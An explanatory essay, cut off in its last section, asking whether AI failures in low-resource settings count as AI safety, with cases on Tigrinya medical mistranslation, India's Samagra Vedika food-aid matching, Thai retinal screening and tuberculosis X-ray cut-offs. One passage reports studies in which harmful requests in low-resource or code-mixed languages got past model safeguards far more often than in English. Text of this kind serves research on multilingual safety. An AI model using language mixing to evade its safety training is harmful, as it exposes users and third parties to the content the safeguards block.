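# Are AI Harms in Low-Resource Settings a Matter for AI Safety or for "AI for Good"?

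## The question and the terms it uses

AI safety is a field of research and policy that aims to prevent artificial intelligence from doing harm. Its best-known concern is that people will lose control of very capable systems. AI is also used in clinics, schools and welfare offices in countries with few doctors, regulators and courts, often in languages for which its developers had little data. When a system fails there, some people count the failure as an AI safety problem, while others place it with the development and charity work known as "AI for Good".

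Anthonio Oladimeji, who leads AI safety work in Nigeria, raised the question in March 2026 in a post titled *The AI Safety Conversation Is Missing 1.4 Billion People*. The number refers to the population of Africa. The post appeared on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has close ties to research on human extinction from AI. Oladimeji writes that when he tells people what he does, the most common reaction is a polite pause, which he takes to mean that the work is interesting, "but is that really AI safety?"

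He argues that it is, basing his case on who will govern advanced systems when they reach Africa and whose values those systems will reflect. He says that using AI to raise crop yields, speed up diagnosis or widen access to finance is valuable, but it is not what he means. So even an advocate of inclusion leaves much of the AI work done in Nigeria out of his case.

AI safety and "AI for good" are hard to separate. Oladimeji is building a mental health language tool for speakers of Hausa, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. He counts it as work on the values problem because models trained on Western text misinterpret how people in West Africa talk about distress. Someone else could classify the same tool as "AI for good", alongside tools for faster diagnosis.

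### AI safety and AI for Good

Okolo (2025) gives a serviceable first definition of AI safety in *A new writing series*, which introduced a set of commentaries from the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. She defines it as research, strategies and policies meant to make AI systems reliable, keep them in line with human values and stop them from causing serious harm. This is broad enough to include a biased algorithm as well as a threat to humanity. Okolo argues, however, that the dominant discussion is Western in its assumptions and often puts abstract future scenarios ahead of harms that marginalised people suffer now.

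*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) separates two definitions of AI safety that people tend to blur. The broad one covers work to prevent or reduce any harm from AI, and the narrow one covers catastrophic harm, mainly from the most capable systems.

"AI safety" can also mean a property of a system, although the dispute here is about the field. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines a system as safe if it avoids causing unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions, despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. A translation program in a rural clinic may be very unsafe in this sense even if nobody who calls themselves an AI safety researcher has ever looked at it.

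Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, up to the loss of human control over AI or human extinction. The worst end of that range is often called "existential risk". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the evidence that grew out of an intergovernmental summit in Britain in 2023, lists large-scale unemployment, AI-assisted terrorism and loss of control over AI among the worst outcomes. Experts disagreed about how soon such dangers might arise, with estimates ranging from a few years to decades. Because "catastrophic" refers to scale, a wrong dose that kills a child is not a catastrophe in this sense.

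AI for Good is, in general use, any work that applies AI to social needs such as health, farming and schooling. It is also the name of a United Nations platform and its yearly summit in Geneva, which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, has run since 2017. ITU's *Artificial Intelligence* page gives the platform's goal as finding and spreading practical uses of AI that advance the UN's development goals. ITU's *About us* page describes connecting AI innovators with "problem owners", which fits the general approach of starting from a need and looking for a system that might meet it. AI safety work instead starts from a system and looks for what might go wrong.

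That difference in starting point explains why the two have separate names, but it does not sort every piece of work into one or the other. Harding and Kirk-Giannini hold that building systems to help people flourish falls outside AI safety even on the broad definition, though they allow a single project to belong to more than one field. For example, a diagnostic tool built to do good can still misdiagnose, so work on it could belong to both.

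### Low-resource settings and low-resource languages

A low-resource setting is a place short of the staff, records, connectivity, regulators or courts that a system's designers took for granted. Health researchers have done the most work on defining the term. *User-centered design and related participatory approaches in digital health innovations* (Otukpa, Ziraba and colleagues, 2026) applies it to settings where the design and use of digital health tools are materially constrained by structural barriers to care or by shortages of infrastructure, health workers, money, connectivity, or digital and health literacy. That definition doesn't mention regulators and courts, which matter a good deal for AI because they might catch a bad system after its release or compensate the people it hurt.

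Primary care in Nairobi is an example of a low-resource setting. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports that clinical officers provide most primary care in Kenya. They have three years of academic training and a one-year supervised internship, and they treat patients of all ages with all kinds of complaints. Patients arrive in large numbers and late in their illness, and diagnostic tests are limited. Despite the shortage of doctors and tests, Penda Health, the network of clinics in the study, is well supplied with patient records, which it has kept in the cloud since 2017.

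The same clinics provide an example of a designer taking something for granted. When Penda tested an AI assistant that checks clinicians' notes for errors, the assistant kept raising its most serious alert over gaps in patients' histories. The missing details were reasonable to ask for, but acting on every alert would have required too great a change in how the clinics write up visits, so Penda relaxed the threshold for that alert.

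The term "low-resource" covers more than poor countries. In *Unravelling 'low-resource settings'*, van Zyl, Badenhorst and colleagues examined 48 studies of rehabilitation after illness or injury that described their own settings as low-resource. Eight of the studies took place in a high-income country. The researchers grouped the descriptions into nine themes, including financial pressure, weak infrastructure, too few staff, geography, and local beliefs and practices, and concluded that a simple split between adequate and inadequate settings misses most of this. Otukpa and colleagues also include deprived areas of rich countries, but not just because an area is rural or poor. The study must present its tool as a response to a shortage or a barrier to care, and an outside body must already have classed the population as deprived or underserved.

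A low-resource language is one with little digital text for training or testing AI, however many people speak it. Researchers use the term more loosely. Nigatu and colleagues (2024) read 150 papers on the subject for *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* and found no agreed definition. The most common criterion was a lack of data, but others included a lack of money, trained linguists, basic software, or any say for the community in what others build for it. Nigatu and colleagues think data alone is too crude a measure, and they are surely right when the aim is to decide what a language community needs. The amount of text is still a fair starting point for the narrower task of predicting where an AI system will perform poorly.

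Numbers of speakers are a poor guide to it. Millions of people speak Quechua, a language of South America, and it still lacks the material for high-performing language software. *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) gives shares for a large public crawl of the web, a common source of training text:

| Language | Share of the crawl, early 2025 |
|---|---|
| English | 43.37% |
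| French | 4.52% |
| Hindi | 0.20% |
| Yoruba | 0.0009% |

English thus had about 48,000 times as much text as Yoruba, which tens of millions of Nigerians speak.

People in a low-resource setting may use a high-resource language, and a low-resource language may be spoken in a rich country. English is an official language of Kenya, so a Kenyan clinic with few staff may well work in the language that AI systems handle best. Warlpiri is a language of Australia, and about 2,000 people in the United States speak Cherokee. Irish is the best-measured example. *Irish-BLiMP* (McGiff, Tran and colleagues, 2025) tested native speakers and AI models on 1,020 pairs of Irish sentences. The sentences in each pair differed on one point of grammar, and only one was correct. The three native speakers picked the correct sentence 90.1% of the time on average. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, scored 73.5%,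 where guessing would give 50%. The result shows a leading model falling well short of native speakers in a language of a rich country, but it doesn't measure what AI can do in Irish today, because OpenAI has since released stronger models and the researchers had turned the models' step-by-step reasoning down or off.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More Irish text would help with the grammar, and Irish speakers harmed by a bad translation already have regulators and courts to turn to. More Hausa text would not give a village in northern Nigeria regulators or courts. Some people face both shortages, such as speakers of Numma-guhooni, an endangered language of Kenya for which Nigatu and colleagues report no sign of digital support.

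### Four cases

Four imaginary cases cover most of what people argue about.

- In the mistranslated prescription, a nurse uses a translation tool to give a patient instructions in a language the tool barely knows. The tool garbles the dose, and the patient takes the wrong amount.
- In the case of the screening tool, a program that reads medical scans accurately in one country goes into use in another. There it misreads patients, clearing some who are ill and alarming some who are well.
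- In the case of the benefits algorithm, a government lets software decide which households qualify for food aid. The software wrongly drops a family from the list, and the family goes hungry.
- In the case of the missing tool, no AI system can recognise a disease common in one region, or understand the language people speak there. Patients in that region go without help that patients elsewhere get from AI.

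Only the mistranslated prescription depends on a low-resource language. The screening tool could fail in a hospital where everyone speaks English, and how much the benefits algorithm harms the family depends heavily on whether they can appeal. The missing tool differs from the other cases because no system acted on anyone.

### Three questions

People who argue about such cases are often answering different questions. One question is whether the cases are harms. Hardly anyone would deny that the wrong dose and the lost food aid are harms. The missing tool is harder to classify because the patients are no worse off than before, so whether they have been harmed depends on what one compares their situation with.

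Another question is whether the word "safety" covers these harms. Two people can agree that the software wronged the family but disagree about whether the word applies, just as they can agree that an unlawful eviction is a serious wrong without calling it a matter of building safety. Oladimeji makes a similar distinction when he calls AI for farming and diagnosis valuable but says he is talking about something else.

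The third question is who should work on these failures and who should pay. Answers to the first two do not settle it. Someone who reserves "AI safety" for catastrophes may still think work on the benefits algorithm should be funded first, by the government that bought it or the company that sold it. A health ministry may also seem better placed than a research institute in London to prevent the next mistranslated prescription, even to someone who calls the mistranslation a safety failure.

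Calling a problem a safety failure can quickly lead to a claim about who should pay to fix it. In *epistemic exclusion of the hausa language in ai safety*, Usman (2026), a Nigerian public-health worker, describes translating an AI safety flyer for schools into Hausa, which has more than 60 million native speakers. She needed a whole sentence to translate "deepfake", and found no equivalent for "prompt", the instruction a person gives to an AI system. Usman argues that this gap is a failure of safety, and concludes that AI safety organisations should pay for translation as safety work. This conclusion also assumes that those organisations are the right ones to pay, rather than the Nigerian state or the African groups already building Hausa software. A decent argument for that assumption is that AI safety organisations know which of their warnings and tests most need translating. But that argument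 is about responsibility and competence, and does not follow from the meaning of "safety".

People argue over what counts as AI safety because institutions act on the label. AI safety has become a funding area for grantmakers, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a field's boundaries also shape what its researchers read, whom they work with and who counts as an expert when governments want advice. The label also affects testing. Usman reports that one can find Hausa datasets but no Hausa red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave before its public release. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, worry that tying the label to existential risk may exclude researchers who come to safety by other routes, mislead the public about the field, and turn people who doubt the predictions against safety measures in general. Oladimeji's experience fits the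 last of these worries, though it is only one man's account. He says talk of existential risk "lands poorly" with Nigerian officials, who respond at once to talk of economic sovereignty. A narrow boundary is also useful. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly because careful analysis is especially valuable where so much is uncertain. In a foreword to the same report, however, India's technology minister tied AI safety in the Global South to inclusion.

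## Systems that work worse for the people they are used on

An AI system that works well in Boston and badly in northern Ethiopia is usually running as designed, but its developers built and tested it with one group of people in mind and a different group is using it. The mismatch can arise at any stage, from collecting training text to handling complaints.

### How the gap arises

A language model learns a word's meaning from the text it appears in, so it handles a word badly if its training data contained few examples. Ohuoba, Sharoff and Walker (2024) studied translation into Igbo, a Nigerian language that is low-resource despite having about 45 million speakers. They designed tests for two sources of dangerous mistakes in medical texts, words with several meanings and fixed phrases that can't be understood word by word.

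The text that does exist is often unsuited to the task. *Multilingual NLP for African Healthcare* (Okafor, 2025) reports that large translation projects have improved coverage of African languages but that adapting them to healthcare remains hard. *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (Nigatu, Mehandru et al., 2025) gives a likely reason. In general text, "mass" may often mean a collection of things and never a lump, so a system translates it as a collection even in a doctor's letter.

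Rachel Sibande, who works on AI for Africa at the Gates Foundation, gave a hypothetical example of a fixed phrase that an AI system could misread, in a February 2026 discussion transcribed in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). In her example, a health service in Malawi, her home country, offers pregnant women advice through a chatbot. A woman writes that her waters have broken, which means she should go to a clinic. Her words translate literally into English as "I have thrown away water", and the system misses the warning. A strong model with the rest of the conversation might well understand her, so the example is a good reason to test for such phrases but doesn't show that current models fail on them. Whitehead (2026), in *World Bank and Gates Foundation Launch Initiative to Bring Chichewa Into AI*, reports on a project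 that may supply some of the missing text by getting Chichewa, Malawi's most widely spoken language, into AI models.

Another difficulty arises before a model processes any text, when software cuts the text into pieces called tokens. Developers choose as tokens the strings of characters that occur most often in a large body of text, much of it English. A common English word therefore tends to be a single token, while an Amharic word may take several. Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues found in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (2023) that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. More tokens mean higher bills, slower answers and less room for the rest of a conversation. The gap has narrowed for several South Asian languages. When OpenAI changed its tokeniser for GPT-4o in 2024, its sample sentence in Gujarati went from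 145 tokens to 33.

Developers do most of their testing in English, so they may miss problems from training that appear in other languages. Abhishek Singh, of the Indian government's AI programme, complained about this reliance on English at the same event as Sibande, pointing out that India has 22 official languages. Testing in the official language may not be enough either. Chenai Chair, who directs the Masakhane African Language Hub, said at the event that people in Nairobi and Mombasa speak very different forms of Swahili. Her group is building datasets for 50 of the more than 2,000 African languages that linguists have documented.

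Corrections made to a model in English can also fail to work in other languages. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) reviews experiments with knowledge editing, a technique for changing a single fact inside a trained model. Edits that researchers made in English often did not carry over to Hindi, Tamil or Kannada. Companies have other ways of correcting their models, so this doesn't prove that every correction made in English fails elsewhere, but it does mean that corrections need to be checked in other languages.

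Language is only part of the problem. Engineers call any difference between the data a system learned from and the cases it is used on "distribution shift". Training adjusts a system until it makes few errors on the data it has, but doesn't establish whether the same patterns hold elsewhere. The screening tool is an example of this, since scans differ between hospitals. President Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa, quoted in SAnews' *AI development must reflect African realities and languages* (2026), said a system's developers may have failed to take into account farming conditions and disease patterns as well as language. Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined eight AI deployments in seven countries and 18 languages, and found that language, local institutions, the task and the makeup of the users all shaped the systems.

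Finally, a developer can fix only the errors it hears about. A patient who speaks only Tigrinya can't compare a translated instruction with the English original, and the nurse who typed the English can't read the translation. Even if one of them suspects an error, there may be nobody to tell. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body, notes that providers of high-risk systems in the European Union will have to report serious incidents. Many poorer countries have no such rule and no regulator to receive the reports. At the February event, Amir Banifatemi, who is responsible for AI ethics at the technology company Cognizant, said of the commercial incentives that "there is no penalty of not being safe."

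### Which gaps have narrowed

The UN panel writes that performance gaps between dominant and underrepresented languages persist and "are not narrowing". This is too strong, because two of the three works it cites are, judging by their titles, surveys of social and gender bias rather than of how well successive models perform.

OpenAI's own figures point the other way. The company had professional translators put MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from medicine to law, into 14 languages. Its published results for two of its models, rounded, include these:

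| Language | GPT-4o (2024) | GPT-5 with reasoning (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| French | 84% | 90% |
| Hindi | 81% | 90% |
| Bengali | 80% | 89% |
| Swahili | 77% | 88% |
| Yoruba | 62% | 81% |

GPT-5's scores in Hindi and Bengali nearly matched its score in French, and Swahili was close. Yoruba had improved the most but was still well behind. Some of the improvement comes from GPT-5 working through each question step by step, which GPT-4o did not do. Gaps also look small when scores are near the top of an exam, but GPT-5 still gave a wrong answer about twice as often in Yoruba as in French.

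An exam of this kind tests whether a model can understand a question and pick an answer. It is weak evidence of whether the model can write a clear sentence, and the Irish grammar results described earlier suggest that a model's command of a language can lag behind its ability to answer questions in it. All five languages also have enough text and speakers to attract OpenAI's attention. The figures don't show how well models work in the hundreds of African languages into which nobody has translated the exam.

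Safeguards are separate from general ability, because a model may understand a language well enough to answer a dangerous question without having learned to refuse it. Chandran's *AI Safety Is Designed in the West, and Failing Users Everywhere* (2026), an analysis for the news site Rest of World, opens with OpenAI's decision in August 2026 to pause training on a model over safety concerns. Jordan News' *The AI Safety Problem That Isn't Getting Enough Attention* (2026) discusses the same pause alongside the less noticed problem that companies' existing safeguards do not protect all users equally well.

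The experiments that Banerjee and colleagues review support the complaint. In one set, open models such as Llama and Qwen received 3,150 harmful or borderline requests in ten languages and produced far more unsafe answers in low-resource languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Another experiment mixed languages within a sentence, as many people in India do when they type. Harmful requests succeeded about 9% of the time in English alone and about 69% in mixed text. The rate exceeded 90% in some Arabic and Hindi cases.

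These results date from 2025, and newer models may do better. The problems look fairly easy to fix. In the ten-language study, adjusting about 3% of a model's parameters (the numerical values set during training) made it safer in every language without damaging its general ability. A small fix recovered about 80% of the safety lost to language mixing. If so, the gap is due more to where developers have directed their effort than to any intractable difficulty with the languages. Weak safeguards in one language also give people elsewhere a way to misuse a model, which is a separate concern from protecting the people who speak that language.

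### The mistranslated prescription

The UN panel's July 2026 report gives a real example. It says that machine translation into Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has translated "smallpox" as "syphilis", "gonorrhoea" as "diabetes", and a sentence about intravenous antibiotics as "You have been given intravenous insecticides". The panel says such mistakes can be life-threatening.

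The examples come from the study by Nigatu and colleagues. They took English sentences from World Health Organization web pages and a Boston hospital's discharge notes, and ran them through Google Translate, which they chose because doctors are known to use it with patients. They sampled 500 sentences for Tigrinya and 500 for Amharic, another Ethiopian language. Native speakers judged whether each translation kept the meaning and how dangerous any error was, and a physician who speaks both languages checked their judgments.

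The tool lost the meaning of 46.6% of the sentences addressed to patients, compared with 38.5% of the general health information. Within a single language, it did worse on the text where mistakes matter more. For both languages, over 17% of the mistranslations in the sentences for patients carried a high clinical risk. The worst errors were often omissions. In one close to the imaginary nurse's garbled dose, the Amharic version of an instruction to take 500 mg of amoxicillin twice a day for a week kept the dose and the timetable but left out the name of the drug. Another translation dropped the word "non", so a patient who must put no weight on a leg would read the opposite.

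These percentages are not error rates for ordinary use. The researchers wanted a wide variety of errors, so they included sentences that came back badly garbled when translated into the target language and then back into English. They also selected for medical terms, which Google Translate often got wrong. They tested only sentences, and the study reports no case of anyone taking insecticide, or missing a course of amoxicillin, because of a translation. The UN panel's summary leaves all this out, and a reader could easily think that a hospital had sent the message to someone.

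The weakness is well supported. *Error Analysis of Tigrinya*, an earlier study of news and science articles, compared Google Translate with two rival systems and found mistranslations and omissions were the most common faults. Jue, a physician at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, had hospital interpreters translate the output of Google Translate and ChatGPT back into English without seeing the original. Both tools had produced nonsense phrases and invented words in Amharic, Tigrinya and Somali. The experiment was small, but it shows the problem in a well-equipped American hospital, and in a chatbot as well as a translation program.

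Nigatu and colleagues also tested two ways for users to work around the problem without changing the translation system. Users could have an AI model rewrite the English in simpler words first, or translate it into Arabic, a related language with far more text, and from there into Amharic or Tigrinya. In a pilot, only 6% of Arabic translations had lost their meaning. Both methods removed some errors. Rewriting correctly converted "5 pounds" into kilograms, where the direct translation had changed the unit but kept the number. But rewriting also added a detail, telling a patient with a "stump" about the remaining part of a hand when the original had not said which limb it was. With both methods, "antibiotics" was still translated as "insecticide", sometimes in a clearer and therefore more convincing sentence.

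Tigrinya has different terms for antibiotics and insecticides. A health glossary hosted by OppiaMobile gives the first, and another page of the OppiaMobile site gives the second. Nigatu and colleagues recommend collecting medical terms and their translations into a dictionary for training. That would be a modest project, and it wouldn't have to wait for more Tigrinya text to appear online.

### The benefits algorithm

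Tapasya, Sambhav and Joshi investigated a similar case for Al Jazeera in *How an algorithm denied food to thousands of poor in India's Telangana* (2024). Telangana, a southern Indian state with more than 30 million people, uses a system named Samagra Vedika to check whether households qualify for subsidised food.

The system gathers records from government databases, such as vehicle registrations and property records, and attempts to link those that belong to the same person, a process called entity resolution. When records don't share an identity number, the software compares details such as names and addresses and counts two records as a match if they are similar enough. It can merge the records of different people if the standard is too loose, or fail to link one person's records if the standard is too strict and clerks have spelled the name differently. If a match suggests that a household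 owns a car, the household appears too well off to qualify for subsidised food.

Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad, lost her family's food card because software matched her husband, Syed Ali, who had pulled a rickshaw for a living, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. Bee went from office to office to explain that the family had no car, but officials believed the software.

Between 2014 and 2019 Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards and turned down about 142,000 new applications, without notice. The cancellation figure covers all cancellations, whether or not the software prompted them. Families had little means of appeal, and had to discover the problem themselves and prove their poverty to officials. After a legal challenge, India's Supreme Court ordered the state in April 2022 to recheck the cancelled cards by visiting households. About 492,000 families applied. By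 July 2022 officials had processed 205,734 of the applications and found 15,471 of those families (7.5%) eligible.

That share cannot be applied to all 1.86 million cards, because families who had died out, moved away or given up did not apply, and those who did apply had more reason than most to think the state was wrong. But the state admitted that it should have been feeding 15,471 households, a count that comes from fewer than half of the applications. In 2025, under a new government, Telangana began issuing food cards again on a large scale, though the new cards do not make up for the years that households went without rations.

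Jordan's cash-aid programme, Takaful, shows that a system can fail people even if it matches every record correctly. *Automated Neglect* (Human Rights Watch, 2023) describes how officials rank applicants with a formula that weighs 57 indicators of wealth, including water and electricity use, and give the money to those ranked poorest. But a poor family with old appliances may have a high electricity bill, which counts as a sign of wealth. Correcting the family's file would not help, because the file is accurate and it is the formula that would have to change.

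### Low quality, unequal quality and injury

These cases offer evidence of three different problems, which people often confuse when they argue about them. Low quality means that a system makes many mistakes. Unequal quality means that it makes more mistakes for some people than for others. Injury means that a mistake leaves somebody hurt, hungry or poorer.

A system can work badly without injuring anyone. If a translation tool is so obviously bad that no nurse would use it, its errors won't affect patients. A system can also work badly without being unequal, if it is equally bad in every language.

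Quality can also be unequal without being low. A model that scores 98% in French and 95% in Bengali works better for French speakers but serves both groups well. A developer could remove the inequality by making the French version worse, which would help nobody. Bengali speakers may still have a legitimate complaint about fairness if they pay the same price for a poorer service, whether or not any of them has been harmed.

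A system can also hurt people when it works well, and equally well for everyone. A translation system that made one dangerous mistake per million sentences, at the same rate in every language, would be better than any now in use, but with enough users it would still hurt people.

Of the three, only injury is plainly harm. The Tigrinya study is strong evidence of low quality on difficult medical sentences, and the contrast with Arabic suggests unequal quality. The study doesn't show that anyone was injured, but it gives good reason to expect injuries if hospitals rely on the tool. In Telangana, the state's own count of families it wrongly refused documents the injury, but nobody has shown that Samagra Vedika was less accurate than other matching systems or made more mistakes about one group than another. In a state of that size, a matching system can be right about the great majority of households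 and still wrongly deny food to thousands.

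## Clinical tools used where they were not tested

Developers normally validate a clinical tool before they sell it by comparing its answers with those of specialists or a reliable laboratory test. This shows how well the tool works under the conditions in which the comparison was made. Misapplication means using the tool with patients, equipment, staff or referral routes other than those it was validated for. The imaginary screening tool that is accurate in one country and unreliable in another is an example.

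Patients can differ in physiology as well as in disease. Nairobi lies about 1,800 metres above sea level, where healthy people have somewhat less oxygen in their blood than people on the coast. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* that an AI assistant in the city's clinics flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although it is normal at that altitude.

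Equipment matters because a model trained on sharp images may misread or reject poor ones. Eye-screening software in Thailand rejected many photographs that nurses had taken in bad light.

Designers also build assumptions about how staff work into a tool. The Nairobi assistant was meant to comment on notes as clinicians typed them, but some clinicians were used to writing up a visit afterwards. Korom and colleagues explain that the patient might already have gone to collect the medicine by the time the assistant commented on the prescription.

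Software that refers every doubtful case to a specialist causes little trouble if the specialist works in the same building, but in Thailand a referral could require the patient to travel and miss a day of work.

Differences in patients and equipment are distribution shifts, which more varied training data may help address. But differences in staffing and referral would cause problems even if the model read every image correctly, so better data would not be enough.

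### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes, and it may cause blindness if not caught early. Thailand's health ministry aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year, but the country had only about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million patients. Nurses in local clinics therefore photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere.

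*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how screening worked before AI. Nurses emailed normal-looking pictures in batches covering several weeks, and the answers usually took another week or two. Most nurses felt able to spot the disease but could not judge how severe it was. Several hoped that software would back up their readings when doctors dismissed them, and one nurse said of the doctors, "They don't believe us."

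Google had developed software that could identify signs of the disease with more than 90% accuracy and, in principle, return a result in under ten minutes. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how Google's researchers regularly visited 11 clinics in two provinces over eight months to see how the software worked in practice. They watched nurses screen patients and interviewed them. This design can reveal what goes wrong in a clinic, but it can't show whether the software saved anyone's sight.

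The software was designed to refuse low-quality photographs, a sensible precaution because a guess based on a dark or blurred picture could miss the disease. But nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software refused more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), an article in MIT Technology Review. Clinics told these patients to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses thought some of these trips were unnecessary because they saw no sign of disease in the rejected pictures, and they lost time trying to retake or edit the images. The software also needed an internet connection to process each picture. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning, and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

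The recorded harms are lost time, travel and worry. A patient who couldn't make the second trip might also have gone without a diagnosis, though the published accounts do not record how often that happened. The unnecessary trips could be addressed without a new model. Beede reports that the team changed its procedure so that eye specialists looked at the rejected images and the patient's medical records before anyone was referred.

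*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), a larger study in the same national programme, reported much better accuracy. It followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. As a precaution, regional retina specialists also read every image. The software caught 91.4% of patients with sight-threatening disease (its sensitivity), while the specialists caught 84.8%. Both correctly cleared about 95% of patients without the disease (their specificity).

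Google and a Bangkok hospital funded the study, which measured accuracy but not what happened to patients' eyesight. It excluded people whose eyes could not be photographed. About 31.5% of patients were referred, a figure that includes referrals for unreadable images and poor eyesight as well as diabetic disease. Software that was better than specialists at finding dangerous disease could therefore still cause patients to make needless trips, which a study of accuracy alone would have missed.

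The programme continued after these problems, and in October 2024 Google licensed the model to three partners in India and Thailand. According to Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings*, the partners aim to provide 6 million screenings over ten years at no cost to patients, about 1 million of them in Thailand, once local regulators have approved the product. By that October, the model had supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide. Most of them seem to have been in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, since *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025) reports that over 600,000 patients were screened there. That study measured the software's accuracy after this extensive use, because changes in camera settings, calibration or the mix of patients can make a validated tool less accurate even when the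 model stays the same.

### What a positive result is worth

A tool can become less trustworthy in a new place even if its sensitivity and specificity do not change. Suppose both are 90% and a clinic screens 1,000 people. The table shows the results when the disease is rare, fairly common and very common.

| Of 1,000 people screened | 1% have the disease | 10% have it | 30% have it |
|---|---|---|---|
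| Ill people flagged | 9 | 90 | 270 |
| Well people flagged | 99 | 90 | 70 |
| Ill people wrongly cleared | 1 | 10 | 30 |
| Share of positive results that are right | 8% | 50% | 79% |

If 10% of 1,000 patients have the disease, the tool flags 90 of the 100 who are ill and 90 of the 900 who are well, so half of its positive results are right. If 1% have the disease, the same software flags 9 of the 10 who are ill and 99 of the 990 who are well, so only 9 of its 108 positive results, or one in twelve, are right.

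The general formula is:

share of positives that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

A positive result is less likely to be correct when prevalence, the share of people screened who have the disease, is low. A developer who tests a tool on hospital patients, many of whom are ill, will therefore overestimate how often a positive result is correct when a health worker uses the tool on a whole village.

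Many diseases are more common in poor countries. This makes a positive result more reliable, but it also means that a tool wrongly clears more people who have the disease. A tool that misses one in ten cases wrongly clears 30 of every 1,000 people tested when prevalence is 30%, compared with one when prevalence is 1%. Whether these missed cases matter more than false alarms depends on the disease and on whether the people cleared will get another chance at diagnosis.

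Sensitivity and specificity may also change in practice. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* compares results for IDx-DR, another program that reads photographs of the retina. In a large independent trial, it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. In the newer study, its sensitivity was higher, at 95.9%, but its specificity was only 68.5%, and fewer than half of its positive results were correct. The two studies had different patients and graders, so the comparison doesn't show which difference was responsible, but it does show the risk of relying on one set of published figures.

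### Tuberculosis software and its cut-off

Software that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis gives each X-ray a score, often between 0 and 1, and the health programme chooses the cut-off above which a person should have a laboratory test of their sputum. A low cut-off catches more disease but sends more healthy people for testing. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026) treats the cut-off as a decision for the programme, which has to consider how common tuberculosis is locally, what the screening is for and how many tests the laboratory can handle. The World Health Organization recommends studies to set the cut-off for each population and context.

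Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, show how much the software's performance depends on the chosen cut-off. They screened 52,835 people aged 15 or over, with or without symptoms, in tents near health centres, markets and transport hubs in and around Kampala, Uganda. The software, qXR, came with a recommended cut-off of 0.5.

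| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of people at or above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (maker's recommendation) | 79.1% | 94.8% | 5.4% |
| 0.1 | 89.9% | 83.6% | 16.9% |

Lowering the cut-off to 0.1 would catch about half of the cases missed at the manufacturer's setting, but would require roughly three times as many sputum tests. A programme with plenty of tests should probably lower it. If a programme's laboratory is already at capacity, the extra tests might delay results for the people most likely to be ill.

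The researchers did not test people who scored below 0.1, so the sensitivity figures assume that one in 1,000 of them had tuberculosis. If the true figure was three in 1,000, the maker's cut-off would have caught only 65.6% of cases and the lower cut-off 74.5%.

The study also shows how screening a group in which few people are infected produces many false positives. Of the 7,219 people whom the software flagged and whose sputum gave a valid result, 382 tested positive, or about one in nineteen. Even among people scoring 0.9 or more, fewer than one in four did. The software can still help decide whom to test, since most of these people were not seeking care and an unnecessary sputum test does much less harm than an untreated infection. But a clinic that started treatment based on the score alone would mostly treat people without the infection.

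The same score also corresponded to different risks in different groups. A man under 40 who scored 0.47 and a woman of 40 or over who scored 0.89 each had about a 2% chance of testing positive. Tuberculosis was more common in men, and older people had more abnormal X-rays, probably because of other lung conditions. Setting separate cut-offs by age and sex raised sensitivity from 75.0% to 76.9% without lowering specificity, a modest gain compared with the effect of choosing the right general cut-off.

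Some programmes do set their own cut-offs, and *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (2026) describes how this was done in Tondo, a crowded part of Manila. The calibration may need repeating when the software is updated, because a new version could score the same X-ray differently and make the old cut-off wrong, even if the patients, equipment and clinic have not changed. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) note in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions* that makers regularly release new versions, and that nobody had independently compared those of Lunit's program, which the World Health Organization recommends.

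### An AI assistant in Nairobi

AI Consult checks clinicians' notes at Penda Health. It runs on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, with written instructions that include a summary of relevant clinical guidelines. It comments on whatever the clinician writes, so no single cut-off or accuracy figure can describe it.

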